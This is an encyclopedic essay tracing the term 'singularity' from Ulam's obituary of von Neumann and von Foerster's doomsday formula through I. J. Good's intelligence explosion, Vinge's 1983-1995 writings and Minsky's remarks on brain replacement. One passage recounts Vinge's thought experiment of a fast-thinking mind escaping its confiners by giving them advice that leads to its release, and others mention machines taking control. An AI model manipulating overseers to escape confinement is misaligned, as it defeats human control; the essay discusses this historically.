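# The early history of the word "singularity" in AI: Vinge's meaning and Minsky's 1994 view of the future

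## Two older ideas: a singularity in history and an intelligence explosion, 1958 to 1965

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history when technology, particularly machine intelligence, moves beyond what people can follow or control. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term in texts of 1983 and 1993, which tied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Mathematicians and scientists had applied the word to human affairs since 1958, and later writers have used it in ways Vinge did not intend. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote about much the same kind of future in 1994, and it is easy to read Vinge's term back into what he wrote. Readers therefore have to ask what an author meant, both in early texts that use the word and in those that others have since associated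 with it.

Writers have used "singularity" in four senses. In the *acceleration sense*, it is technical change so fast that people cannot keep up with it, whatever the cause. In the *prediction-horizon sense*, it is a date beyond which nobody can foresee or understand the future. In the *superintelligence sense*, it is the arrival of minds more capable than human ones. In the *explosion sense*, it is a runaway process, usually sudden, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, which then design even better ones.

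One of these can occur without the others. New drugs and materials might overturn daily life every few months even if no machine were smarter than a person. Even with no new technology, the threat of a general war could make the years after a certain date impossible to foresee. Somebody might build a superhuman machine that never managed to improve its own design, which would be superintelligence without an explosion. But an explosion would probably bring the other three with it, which may be why writers slide so easily from one sense to another.

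### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

All four senses borrow from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is no longer well-behaved. A simple example is 1/x at x = 0. As x shrinks toward zero from the positive side, 1/x grows without bound, and at zero it is undefined. If the variable is time, the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

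Exponential growth can make a quantity enormous, but the quantity is still finite at any given time. If x starts at 1 and grows in proportion to its own size, then dx/dt = x, where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes over time. The solution is x = eᵗ, the exponential growth of compound interest. If the growth rate instead equals the square of the size, then dx/dt = x². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating from x = 1 gives 1 − 1/x = t, so x = 1/(1 − t). At t = 0.99 this quantity is 100, while the exponential one is about 2.7. It grows without limit as t approaches 1, where the denominator is zero.

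| t | dx/dt = x | dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no value |

The doubling times explain the difference. A quantity that follows the exponential equation always takes 0.69 units of time to double. Under the squared equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: half a unit from 1 to 2, a quarter from 2 to 4, an eighth from 4 to 8, and so on. These times add up to 1, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before t = 1.

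The phrase "exponential growth toward the singularity" is therefore confused if one takes the mathematics seriously. No date on an exponential curve is special, because every stretch of the curve looks like every other after a change of scale. And when an equation gives an infinite value at some date, scientists usually conclude that the equation stops holding before then, not that something in the world will be infinite.

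Many writers compare the future to a black hole instead. In general relativity, collapsing matter falls toward a singularity, where the equations give infinite values and so stop describing anything. An event horizon surrounds the singularity, and no light escapes from inside it. Writers who make the comparison generally have the horizon in mind, because it keeps an outside observer from seeing in.

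### An obituary for von Neumann

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe the course of technology is in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician whose work ranged from set theory and quantum mechanics to the theory of computing machines. He died on 8 February 1957, aged 53. The American Mathematical Society asked his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, to write the article for its *Bulletin*. In their letters about it (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958), Ulam told J. Robert Oppenheimer that the draft he had sent in December was hasty and still uncorrected. Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study, where von Neumann had been a professor, replied that he would not change a word.

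In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls his friend talking about all sorts of subjects. One conversation "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam describes the conversation in a single sentence and does not say when it took place.

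The word "singularity" may have been von Neumann's, but on the evidence of the obituary it could as easily be Ulam's word for what the two of them had been discussing. Ulam puts the preceding sentence in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own speech, but not the sentence containing "singularity". The December draft already has that sentence in the same form, so no editor introduced the word. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, took the word to be von Neumann's but suspected that von Neumann had only normal progress in mind.

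"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. A function such as 1/(1 − t) has a pole at t = 1, where it goes to infinity. At an essential singularity, a function of a complex variable has no limit, finite or infinite, and in any neighbourhood of the point, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. Both men knew the distinction. Taken literally, the phrase would be less about speed than about the impossibility of following the curve to its end, which would bring it somewhat closer to the prediction-horizon sense.

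The next page offers a little support for that reading. Ulam says there that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his political forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a mathematical function beyond the region where it was first known, and singularities are the obstacles to it, so Ulam may have meant the two images to go together. But "essential" is also an ordinary English adjective, and Ulam says that von Neumann liked to make ironical remarks about history in mathematical form. The phrase may have begun as a joke between colleagues, so it can't support much interpretation.

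The plain meaning of Ulam's sentence is the acceleration sense, in which general technical progress and the changes it makes in human life bring on the singularity. Ulam does not mention machine intelligence as the cause. The preceding remark concerns human values, as von Neumann feared that people might lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things. Ulam describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata elsewhere in the article but does not connect it with the conversation.

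Von Neumann had thought about machines that build better machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an online timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, quotes lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He argued that below a certain level of complexity, an automaton can only build automata simpler than itself. Above that level the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and more capable than it is. *AI Risk & Opportunity* treats this as very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which seems fair, although von Neumann was talking about complexity and did not mention human minds in the passage. He may therefore have had both ideas, but Ulam's sentence is not evidence that he had them in mind at the same time.

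### Friday, 13 November 2026

The word appeared again two years after the obituary, in *Doomsday*, an article in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) looked for a formula for the world's population since the time of Christ. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

They began with the usual equation, dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Demographers commonly assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded creatures compete for food and attract predators, so growth follows an S-shaped curve that levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes roughly follow this curve. They suggested that human populations might be different, because people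 can talk to one another and form coalitions. In the limit, the whole population would act like a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean a stronger coalition and better living conditions, so a would rise with N.

They gave this a simple form, a = a₀N^(1/k), with the two constants to be found from the data. Putting it into the usual equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

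When k is 1 the exponent is 2, and this is the squared growth of the table above. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the date on which the population becomes infinite. The authors named that date "doomsday".

They found 24 independent estimates of world population in the literature and fitted the curve to them by least squares. The fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009, which is effectively squared growth. It also gave K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The typical gap between the curve and an estimate was about 7 per cent, which is small for two thousand years of patchy records.

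Since k is so close to 1, the formula is easy to use: divide 179 billion by the number of years left. In 1960 there were 67 years left, and the full formula gives a population of 2.8 billion. The annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, so it was about 1.5 per cent in 1960 and would have to be 3 per cent in 1994 and 10 per cent by late 2016. The doubling time is always about half of the time remaining. (The authors printed this fraction as 0.445, but their own formula gives 0.50.)

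The paper's title names a day, but a fit with a margin of 5.5 years cannot be that precise. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek" and points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper itself is full of jokes. The authors ran the curve backward and put the first human being some 200 billion years ago, far beyond any estimate of the age of the universe. They also said that technology had always managed to feed everyone and would continue to, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Two weeks later, Science News ran the story as *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

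Along with its jokes, the paper argued that population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Since that was obviously impossible, the authors wanted people to choose how the growth would stop. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social thermostat that would hold family size to a little over two children.

Von Foerster and colleagues use the word "singularity" once. When they ask how far one can trust the curve beyond the last data point, they refer to "the interesting singularity supposed to occur" at t₀, about the year 2027. They mean the point where the denominator becomes zero. None of the four senses fits this use well, because population becomes infinite here, not the speed of technical change, and the article doesn't discuss thinking machines. The nearest thing it has to a theory of technology is the idea that a larger, better-connected population solves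 its problems faster. The word "explosion" also appears in the article, in the stock phrase "population explosion".

The population did not follow the curve, though accounts of when it diverged seem to conflict. Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, puts the break in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still larger than the formula predicted.

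Both can be right, because one is about the rate of growth and the other is about the number of people. In 1960 the population was about 3 billion, already above the curve, and over the next decade it grew by roughly 2 per cent a year, faster than the curve required, so its lead increased. Then the actual rate began to fall while the required rate kept rising. By 1994 the curve required growth of 3 per cent a year and the actual rate was about half that, so the lead was nearly gone. For early October 2026, about five weeks before the formula's end date, it gives a population of about 1.7 trillion, while the real figure is a little over eight billion.

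The failure bears on later arguments about the singularity because the curve was based on two thousand years of data. Von Foerster and colleagues boasted that Napoleon, with the formula and the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. The formula failed despite this good record. Its fit depended on more people leading to faster growth, and that link broke when families became smaller. No one could have predicted from the earlier data when that would happen.

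### Machines that design machines

While these writers were using the word, I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician, was working out the idea that later readers most often attach to it. He first made the argument in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He said that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, people can set it to designing an even better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he told his audience. He predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work.

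The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gives most of its pages to other things, chiefly to how a machine with something like nerve cells might store meanings and recall them. The argument about the explosion is only a few sentences long. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
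2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

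To this Good added a forecast. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

It follows from Good's definition that a machine better than people at everything intellectual is also better at designing machines. Good also needs it to design something better than itself. He assumes, without saying so, that because people were clever enough to design the first machine, a far better designer ought to be able to improve on it. That is plausible as long as there is room for improvement and the machine can find it. The definition is also stricter than the argument requires, since a machine that was hopeless at poetry and history could still start the process if it was good at machine design. Good's wording in 1959, a machine that is "good enough", is closer to what the argument requires.

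Good's step from better machines to an explosion has a gap. Suppose the first machine improves on human designers by 10 points on some scale of ability, its successor adds 5 more, the next adds 2.5, and the gains keep halving. Every generation is better than the last and can build a better one, as Good says, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too fast from one generation to the next. Good writes that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he gives no argument for this assumption.

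Good also did not say how fast the intelligence explosion would proceed. If machine intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its level, it grows exponentially but remains finite at every date. If the rate is proportional to the square of the level, it becomes infinite at a finite date. Good's argument is compatible with either case, so an intelligence explosion need not be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

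Good considered whether anyone would build the machine. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good took this as proof that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be a waste of money. But if engineers could build one, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined the same rise in intelligence through small increases in expense, from a machine on the level of a lizard to one on the level of a baby, and then to a baby Newton and better.

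This is a reasonable answer to Bowden, whose objection works only if engineers stop at human level. But it is a weak estimate, because Good had no machine with ordinary human abilities on which to base a price, and the claim that twice the money buys far more than human ability assumes that intelligence depends mostly on how much equipment one buys.

The proviso about docility is easy to miss at the end of a sentence about the last invention. Good was more explicit about the danger in his 1959 lecture. He said that the outcome could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem, and that the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The two positions are consistent, but by 1965 Good had shifted his emphasis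 from the machine's dangers to the risk of not having one.

Parts of the argument predated Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* records that Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking got started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Turing did not mention machines designing other machines in that passage. Von Neumann had described a chain of ever more capable automata in his 1949 lectures, but without suggesting that they would overtake people. Good combined the two ideas and concluded that there would be an intelligence explosion. Minsky made a similar remark about self-improving programs in 1966.

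Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", not a singularity. Reference works now often blur this distinction, as in the title of History of Information's entry, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, although the entry itself says more carefully that the concept was "later known as" the technological singularity. In 1965 the word was not yet used for Good's idea of machines designing their own successors. Those who had written of a singularity in human affairs had meant the pace of modern life or the end of a population curve.

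## What Vinge meant by the singularity, 1982 to 1995

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote most of his fiction in the holidays, and he came to the idea of a singularity through that fiction. The first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee whom experimenters have given human-level intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, he told Blaschke that the ending touches on what such a change might lead to, though he did not yet have the term "singularity" when he wrote it.

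### A panel, a column and a novel

Many years later, Vinge said he had first used the term in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes what he told the science-fiction magazine *Locus* in January 2001. He said it had occurred to him on the panel that if anyone ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, "very soon things would be very different". The "creative impetus" would no longer come from people, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

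Nineteen years had passed by then, and Vinge may have remembered the idea as neater than it was. But another memory suggests that unknowability was part of it from the start. In a 2008 conversation, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled meeting the roboticist Hans Moravec at the same conference. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". He said the transition would be smooth and quite clear for anyone taking part, and he intended to "ride that curve". Moravec's objection only makes sense if Vinge was using the word to mean a loss of understanding.

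Vinge also told Wired (2012) that it was "a conference with Marvin Minsky", and that the writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan were on the panel. By this account Minsky was at the conference, but it is unclear whether he was on the panel or heard what Vinge said.

Vinge first used the term in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. When this happens, he writes, human history will have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world "will pass far beyond our understanding".

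Of the four senses of "singularity", Vinge uses the superintelligence sense here, with the prediction-horizon sense as its consequence. Even one step beyond human intelligence is enough to make the world impossible for people to understand. Technical progress matters because it lets people build such a mind, but Vinge doesn't use the word for progress itself. He also doesn't describe a runaway in this passage, since no machine in it designs another.

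In the rest of the passage, Vinge writes that the singularity already troubles science-fiction writers, because they can no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He says an author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to slow things down. He told Blaschke that he liked stories about galactic empires, but that such empires now seemed likely to belong to a time after human beings, and neither he nor his readers were "post-human".

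In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge got around the problem by leaving the transition out. His characters skip the transition inside force fields that stop time, come out to an Earth otherwise empty of people, and disagree about what happened to everyone. Stewart Brand read the novel and later asked Vinge to write about the singularity for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. In his introduction to Vinge's article, Brand said the vision had haunted him ever since. He described the "acceleration of technology-acceleration" and an "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable, but he left out superhuman intelligence, which Vinge names as the cause in his opening paragraph.

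### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993) set out the whole argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. The article in *Whole Earth Review* is a light revision of that paper. In the abstract, Vinge claims that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

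He begins with four ways in which it might happen:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the first is artificial intelligence as most people understand it. Vinge called the use of computers to extend human minds "intelligence amplification", and thought it very likely easier than AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments to find out what the two could do together. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He also saw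 the number of routes as a reason for confidence, which is fair as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and added in notes from 2003 that the fourth does too, indirectly.

Vinge also based the date on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he attached no probability to that range. Ten years later he still thought it reasonable. A little over four years of it remain.

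Others were using a similar range. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years (between 2002 and 2032). But Vinge also expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware reached parity toward the end of Moravec's range, AI would therefore arrive after 2030, and Vinge's window would hold only if one of the other routes succeeded.

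Vinge then argued from evolution that smarter minds would shorten the wait for the next advance. Natural selection finds solutions by trying them in the world, one generation after another. People can try them in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such "what if's" at much higher speeds would outpace people as people outpace natural selection. Such a mind could also work on creating still more intelligent ones, and Vinge saw no reason why they should not follow "on a still-shorter time scale".

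The analogy works best for problems that thought alone can solve. When an advance needs an experiment or a new factory, a faster mind may spend most of its time waiting. Vinge does not discuss this limit, which considerably affects how fast the process could go.

Vinge calls the process "an exponential runaway", but that is not quite what he describes, because each step takes less time than the one before. Steps that keep getting shorter may or may not lead to infinity on a definite date. If each step doubles intelligence and takes half as long as the last, they do, as in von Foerster's formula. If the steps take 10 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no such date. Vinge gives no rate, so his argument supports acceleration but doesn't establish a finite-time singularity, and he doesn't claim one.

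Vinge expected the change to be fast. It might come "in the blink of an eye", and because it involves an intellectual runaway, it would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. The trigger might surprise even the researchers, who had only been "tweaking some parameters". He said he had only analogies for what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. He qualified almost every sentence about speed with "perhaps" or "probably".

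Vinge expected accelerating technology to have noticeable effects before the singularity. He treats these effects as symptoms of its approach, not as the singularity itself. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until the old predictions of true technological unemployment finally came true. Radical ideas would also become commonplace sooner. He says that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and that by 1993 it took more like eighteen months, though he admits that he may just have been losing his imagination as he aged.

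Vinge describes two kinds of superhuman mind. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like ours running much faster. He imagines someone locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has a year to think for every 32 seconds of the masters' time, and could surely escape by giving them helpful advice that led to his release. Vinge uses the example against Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist who thought that people could confine such machines and still use their results. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind that differs from ours in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asks whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to any human insight.

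Vinge's example of the dog explains better than his example of the prisoner why he expected the future to be unintelligible. People could in principle follow a fast human mind if they had enough time to read its notes, but a dog can't follow a human argument at any speed. Vinge thought that strongly superhuman minds would communicate much faster than speech allows, and might copy and merge parts of themselves, so that the idea of a separate self would no longer apply. He therefore thought the new era too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", and found even its kindest version strange. He thought human extinction was possible in the unkind versions, and was not sure that it was the worst possibility.

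### If it never came

Vinge allowed that none of this might happen, and he considered what people would see instead. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that machines could not think. At the 1992 workshop, a minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed. If they were right, the brain could have ten billion times the computing power of the computers of the day.

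A gap of that size would not by itself rule out the singularity. Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings, so hardware that doubled every two years would close the gap in about 66 years. Vinge's "never" also depends on chips growing so complex that people can't design the next generation without automated help. If machines never become clever enough to give that help, hardware performance levels off before it matches the brain's. He thought this leveling off would begin in the early 2000s.

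People would then have some very powerful computers, and signal processing might be "awesome", but "nothing would ever 'wake up'". The period would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge took this picture from Gunther Stent, a biologist who had predicted such an end in a 1969 book. Stent had written that the arrival of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast.

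By 2003 Vinge thought that he had missed the strongest objection. People might get hardware as powerful as a brain but be unable to write software on the scale needed to organize it. He proposed a half-serious law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If so, each thousandfold improvement in hardware would add only the same fixed gain in software, and exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what they could do. He advised people to watch how large software projects fared.

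This alternative future helps settle what the word means. It is rich and full of impressive machines, and most people would struggle to keep up with it, but Vinge says it has had no singularity because no greater mind has appeared.

### Superhumanity or runaway

Vinge makes the same point when he distinguishes his view from von Neumann's. "For me," he writes, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he says, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In that case people would still be doing the inventing, even if the results might overwhelm them.

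Vinge later described his difference with von Neumann more narrowly and exactly. In a 2001 recollection quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he grants that they both expected the future to become unknowable, but for different reasons. Vinge's reason is that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". In 2008 he went further and told Orban that without such minds, progress too fast for people to understand probably wouldn't happen at all. He gave no argument for this, but an obvious one is that as long as people do the inventing, somebody has to understand each invention.

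Vinge describes the essence of the singularity in two ways in the same paper. He first writes that "superhumanity is the essence". A few pages later, he writes that in Stent's golden age there would never be "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". The second description sounds like Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge also quotes Good at length and speaks of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale, so his usage might be labeled the "intelligence-explosion sense".

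The golden-age passage doesn't show whether superhuman minds or the runaway define the singularity, because it includes neither. The two definitions differ in the case of a superhuman mind that never produces a better one, which would be a singularity under the first but not the second.

The wording of the 1993 paper suggests that "singularity" means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge says he will be surprised if "this event", meaning that creation, occurs before 2005 or after 2030. He then asks about "the consequences of this event" and brings up still more intelligent entities in his answer. When he later calls "this event" a singularity, the phrase most naturally has the same meaning, though it could also mean the runaway, which he has just described. He also treats the runaway as one part of the story. He says Good captured "the essence of the runaway" but failed to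 see that such machines would no more be our tools than we are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge's other routes to superhuman intelligence also do not require a machine to design a better machine. The Internet and its users could wake up together, or surgeons could connect people to computers and make them far more intelligent. Vinge expected further advances to follow because he thought superhuman intelligence would produce them, whatever its source.

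In his notes of 2003, Vinge no longer holds a single view of how fast the transition would be. He distinguishes a *hard takeoff*, which takes a few hundred hours, from a *soft takeoff*, which takes "decades, perhaps more than a century", and calls both the technological singularity. His definition therefore no longer requires the suddenness that most readers associate with an explosion, though a slow transition could still consist of machines building better machines.

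The label therefore fits Vinge's 1993 prediction better than it fits what he meant by "singularity". He was so sure a runaway would follow that he once called it the essence of the singularity, but quoting that line without the other one gives an incomplete account of his view.

### The reason for the name

Two years after the symposium, Vinge gave his shortest version of the idea in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995). Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, described a singularity as the point at which a mathematical function becomes infinite, and asked what that meant for a culture. Without addressing the infinity, Vinge replied that his vision was "very narrow". If people ever make machines as smart as humans, he said, it is a small leap to suppose that they will soon make, "or cause to be made", machines smarter than any human. He continued, "And that's it. That's the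 end of the human era". He called it a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

This fits the reading of the 1993 paper given above. The words "cause to be made" leave room for machines that build other machines, but the story stops at the first mind greater than ours, which for Vinge was enough to end the human era without a further round of machine building.

In the same interview, Kelly offered Vinge an imaginary trip through time. Vinge chose to go fifty years ahead, to 2045, because if he was right the singularity would have happened by then. He was choosing a date late enough to settle the question either way, not making a new forecast. In 2003 he still stood by his 1993 forecast of 2005 to 2030.

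Vinge explained the metaphor more fully in a September 2005 talk. In mathematics, he said, a singularity is a place where "some regularity property is lost", and nothing there has to become infinite (Vinge, 2005). A simple example is the function |x|, which gives the size of a number without its sign. Its graph is a V with a corner at x = 0, where the value is zero but the slope is undefined. Someone who extended the left arm of the V in a straight line past zero would get the wrong value for every positive x.

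Vinge took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and where what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. This wording is milder than the "completely unknowable" of 1995. He also called the singularity "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", with a smiley.

The cause of the singularity is part of Vinge's definition. From 1983 onward he names the same cause each time, and in an undated interview with Marshall, in *time will tell*, he reduces the term to "the rise of superhuman intelligence via technology". The technological singularity is the transition that follows when technology creates minds greater than human ones.

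It is harder to say how the loss of understanding fits into Vinge's meaning. It is the reason for the name, and he rarely leaves it out, but it depends on who is looking. He told Blaschke that the world afterwards is unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity". By 2008 he was conceding to Orban that the point might be moot if people became smarter along the way, which is close to what Moravec had told him in 1982, but he still called the transition a singularity. So the term implies that unaltered humans looking ahead can't know what follows, and the transition would still be a singularity if some people managed to keep up.

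Everything else is a prediction about the singularity, including the runaway, the speed, the dates, the route and whether human beings survive. Someone could reject all of these predictions and still use the word as Vinge did. If brain implants produced superhuman people in the 2090s, after fifty years of gradual and uneventful progress, that would be a technological singularity in his sense. New inventions arriving in 2030 faster than anyone could follow would not be one if ordinary human minds had still produced them all.

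## What Minsky wrote in 1994, and whether he used the word

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Minsky predicted that people would replace their bodies and brains with machines, but he didn't use the word "singularity". He used the word, and credited Vinge with it, in a talk on nanotechnology published a year later. Nanotechnology here means making materials and machines by placing individual atoms and molecules, as Drexler and others proposed at the time.

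### Where the word is and where it isn't

The article appeared in *Scientific American* in October 1994. The online text, which has "some minor revisions", contains neither "singularity" nor Vinge's name. The printed version could differ, but most of the magazine's readers in 1994 would have needed an explanation of the word, and removing one would be more than a minor revision.

The claim that Minsky used the word in print in 1994 therefore needs another source. One candidate is "A conversation with Marvin Minsky about agents", an interview with Doug Riecken that Communications of the ACM published in July 1994. Most of the other articles in that issue are about software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, so it would be an odd place to discuss the singularity. The claim is unconfirmed until somebody quotes the word from the interview. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction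 quotes a use of the word from 1994, but it comes from the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*.

The confirmed use of the word is in the discussion after Minsky's talk, published as *Virtual Molecular Reality* (Minsky, 1995) in a book on the prospects of nanotechnology. An audience member asked whether people would become a new form of life. Minsky said yes, and complained about how many people put up with the "bad deal" evolution had given them. He said they can remember a seven-digit telephone number but reach for a pencil when it has ten digits. They also need bypass operations because an early ancestor's heart was small enough to feed itself from the blood passing through it, and evolution patched that design when hearts grew larger.

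He then predicted that surgery with molecular machines would correct most diseases and the causes of aging, and that people would eventually want to fix the brain's inborn faults too. In this domain, he said, people were "surely approaching" what "the great science fiction writer, Vernor Vinge" called a "period of singularity". Before long they would have to decide what sort of homes to make for transplanted minds. Until then, they could only have themselves frozen and wait for probes that could read out the knowledge in a brain and load it into a "more capacious and reliable" one. He said he stopped there for fear of scaring away potential sponsors.

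Minsky applies the word to the improvement of the human brain, and his use doesn't quite match any of the four senses. He speaks of a period, whereas Vinge usually wrote of "the Singularity" as a single transition, and Minsky doesn't say that the future beyond it is unknowable. The superintelligence sense is the closest, since the new brains would hold more than the old ones, and his answer fits the routes in Vinge's list by which people themselves become more intelligent. But the answer doesn't describe machines designing better machines, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a prediction of an intelligence explosion.

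The remark is probably older than the book. Drexler introduced Minsky as speaking on computation in the era of molecular manufacturing, which matches Minsky's announced subject at the First General Conference on Nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute held that conference in Palo Alto from 11 to 14 November 1992. If Minsky made the remark there as the book prints it, he used Vinge's word four months before Vinge presented his NASA paper. This is quite possible, because Vinge had already used the word at the 1982 conference that he remembered Minsky attending, and in *Omni* a few months later.

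The talk's exact wording is somewhat uncertain. The copy on MIT's website is marked "Slightly revised 05/05/2008", and Minsky sometimes changed his old texts a good deal for the web. The online version of his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), for example, is marked "considerably revised". Minsky or the book's editors could have added the reference to Vinge later. It is safest to date the usage to 1995, pending a check of the printed page, and to treat 1992 as likely. Whoever revised the text in 2008 kept the sentence, so Minsky had apparently not changed his mind about it.

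### From failing organs to new minds

The article begins with the human body. Minsky cites Roy Walford, a pathologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who estimated that the average life span had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, while the maximum had stayed near 115. Minsky attributes this limit to natural selection, which favours those who have the most descendants. It therefore rewards early reproduction and does little for people who have finished raising their children.

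Cells also make too many kinds of random chemical mistakes for the body to correct them all. A computer can keep spare copies of its most important programs and check the working ones against them. Minsky thinks no animal has evolved anything similar because a species that corrected all its errors would stop mutating, so it couldn't adapt when its surroundings changed.

If wear is built into biology, curing diseases one by one will not help for long, so Minsky proposes replacing the body's parts. He thinks most organs could in principle be replaced, since hearts are pumps and muscles are motors. But someone who replaced their whole brain at once would lose the knowledge and habits of thought that make up their identity, so surgeons would have to work on it piece by piece. They might start with transplanted fetal cells, which the rest of the brain could retrain. Later they could attach accessories,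 perhaps through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the brain's two halves. Eventually they would find a way to replace every part. "Needless to say," he writes, "in doing so, we'll be making ourselves into machines."

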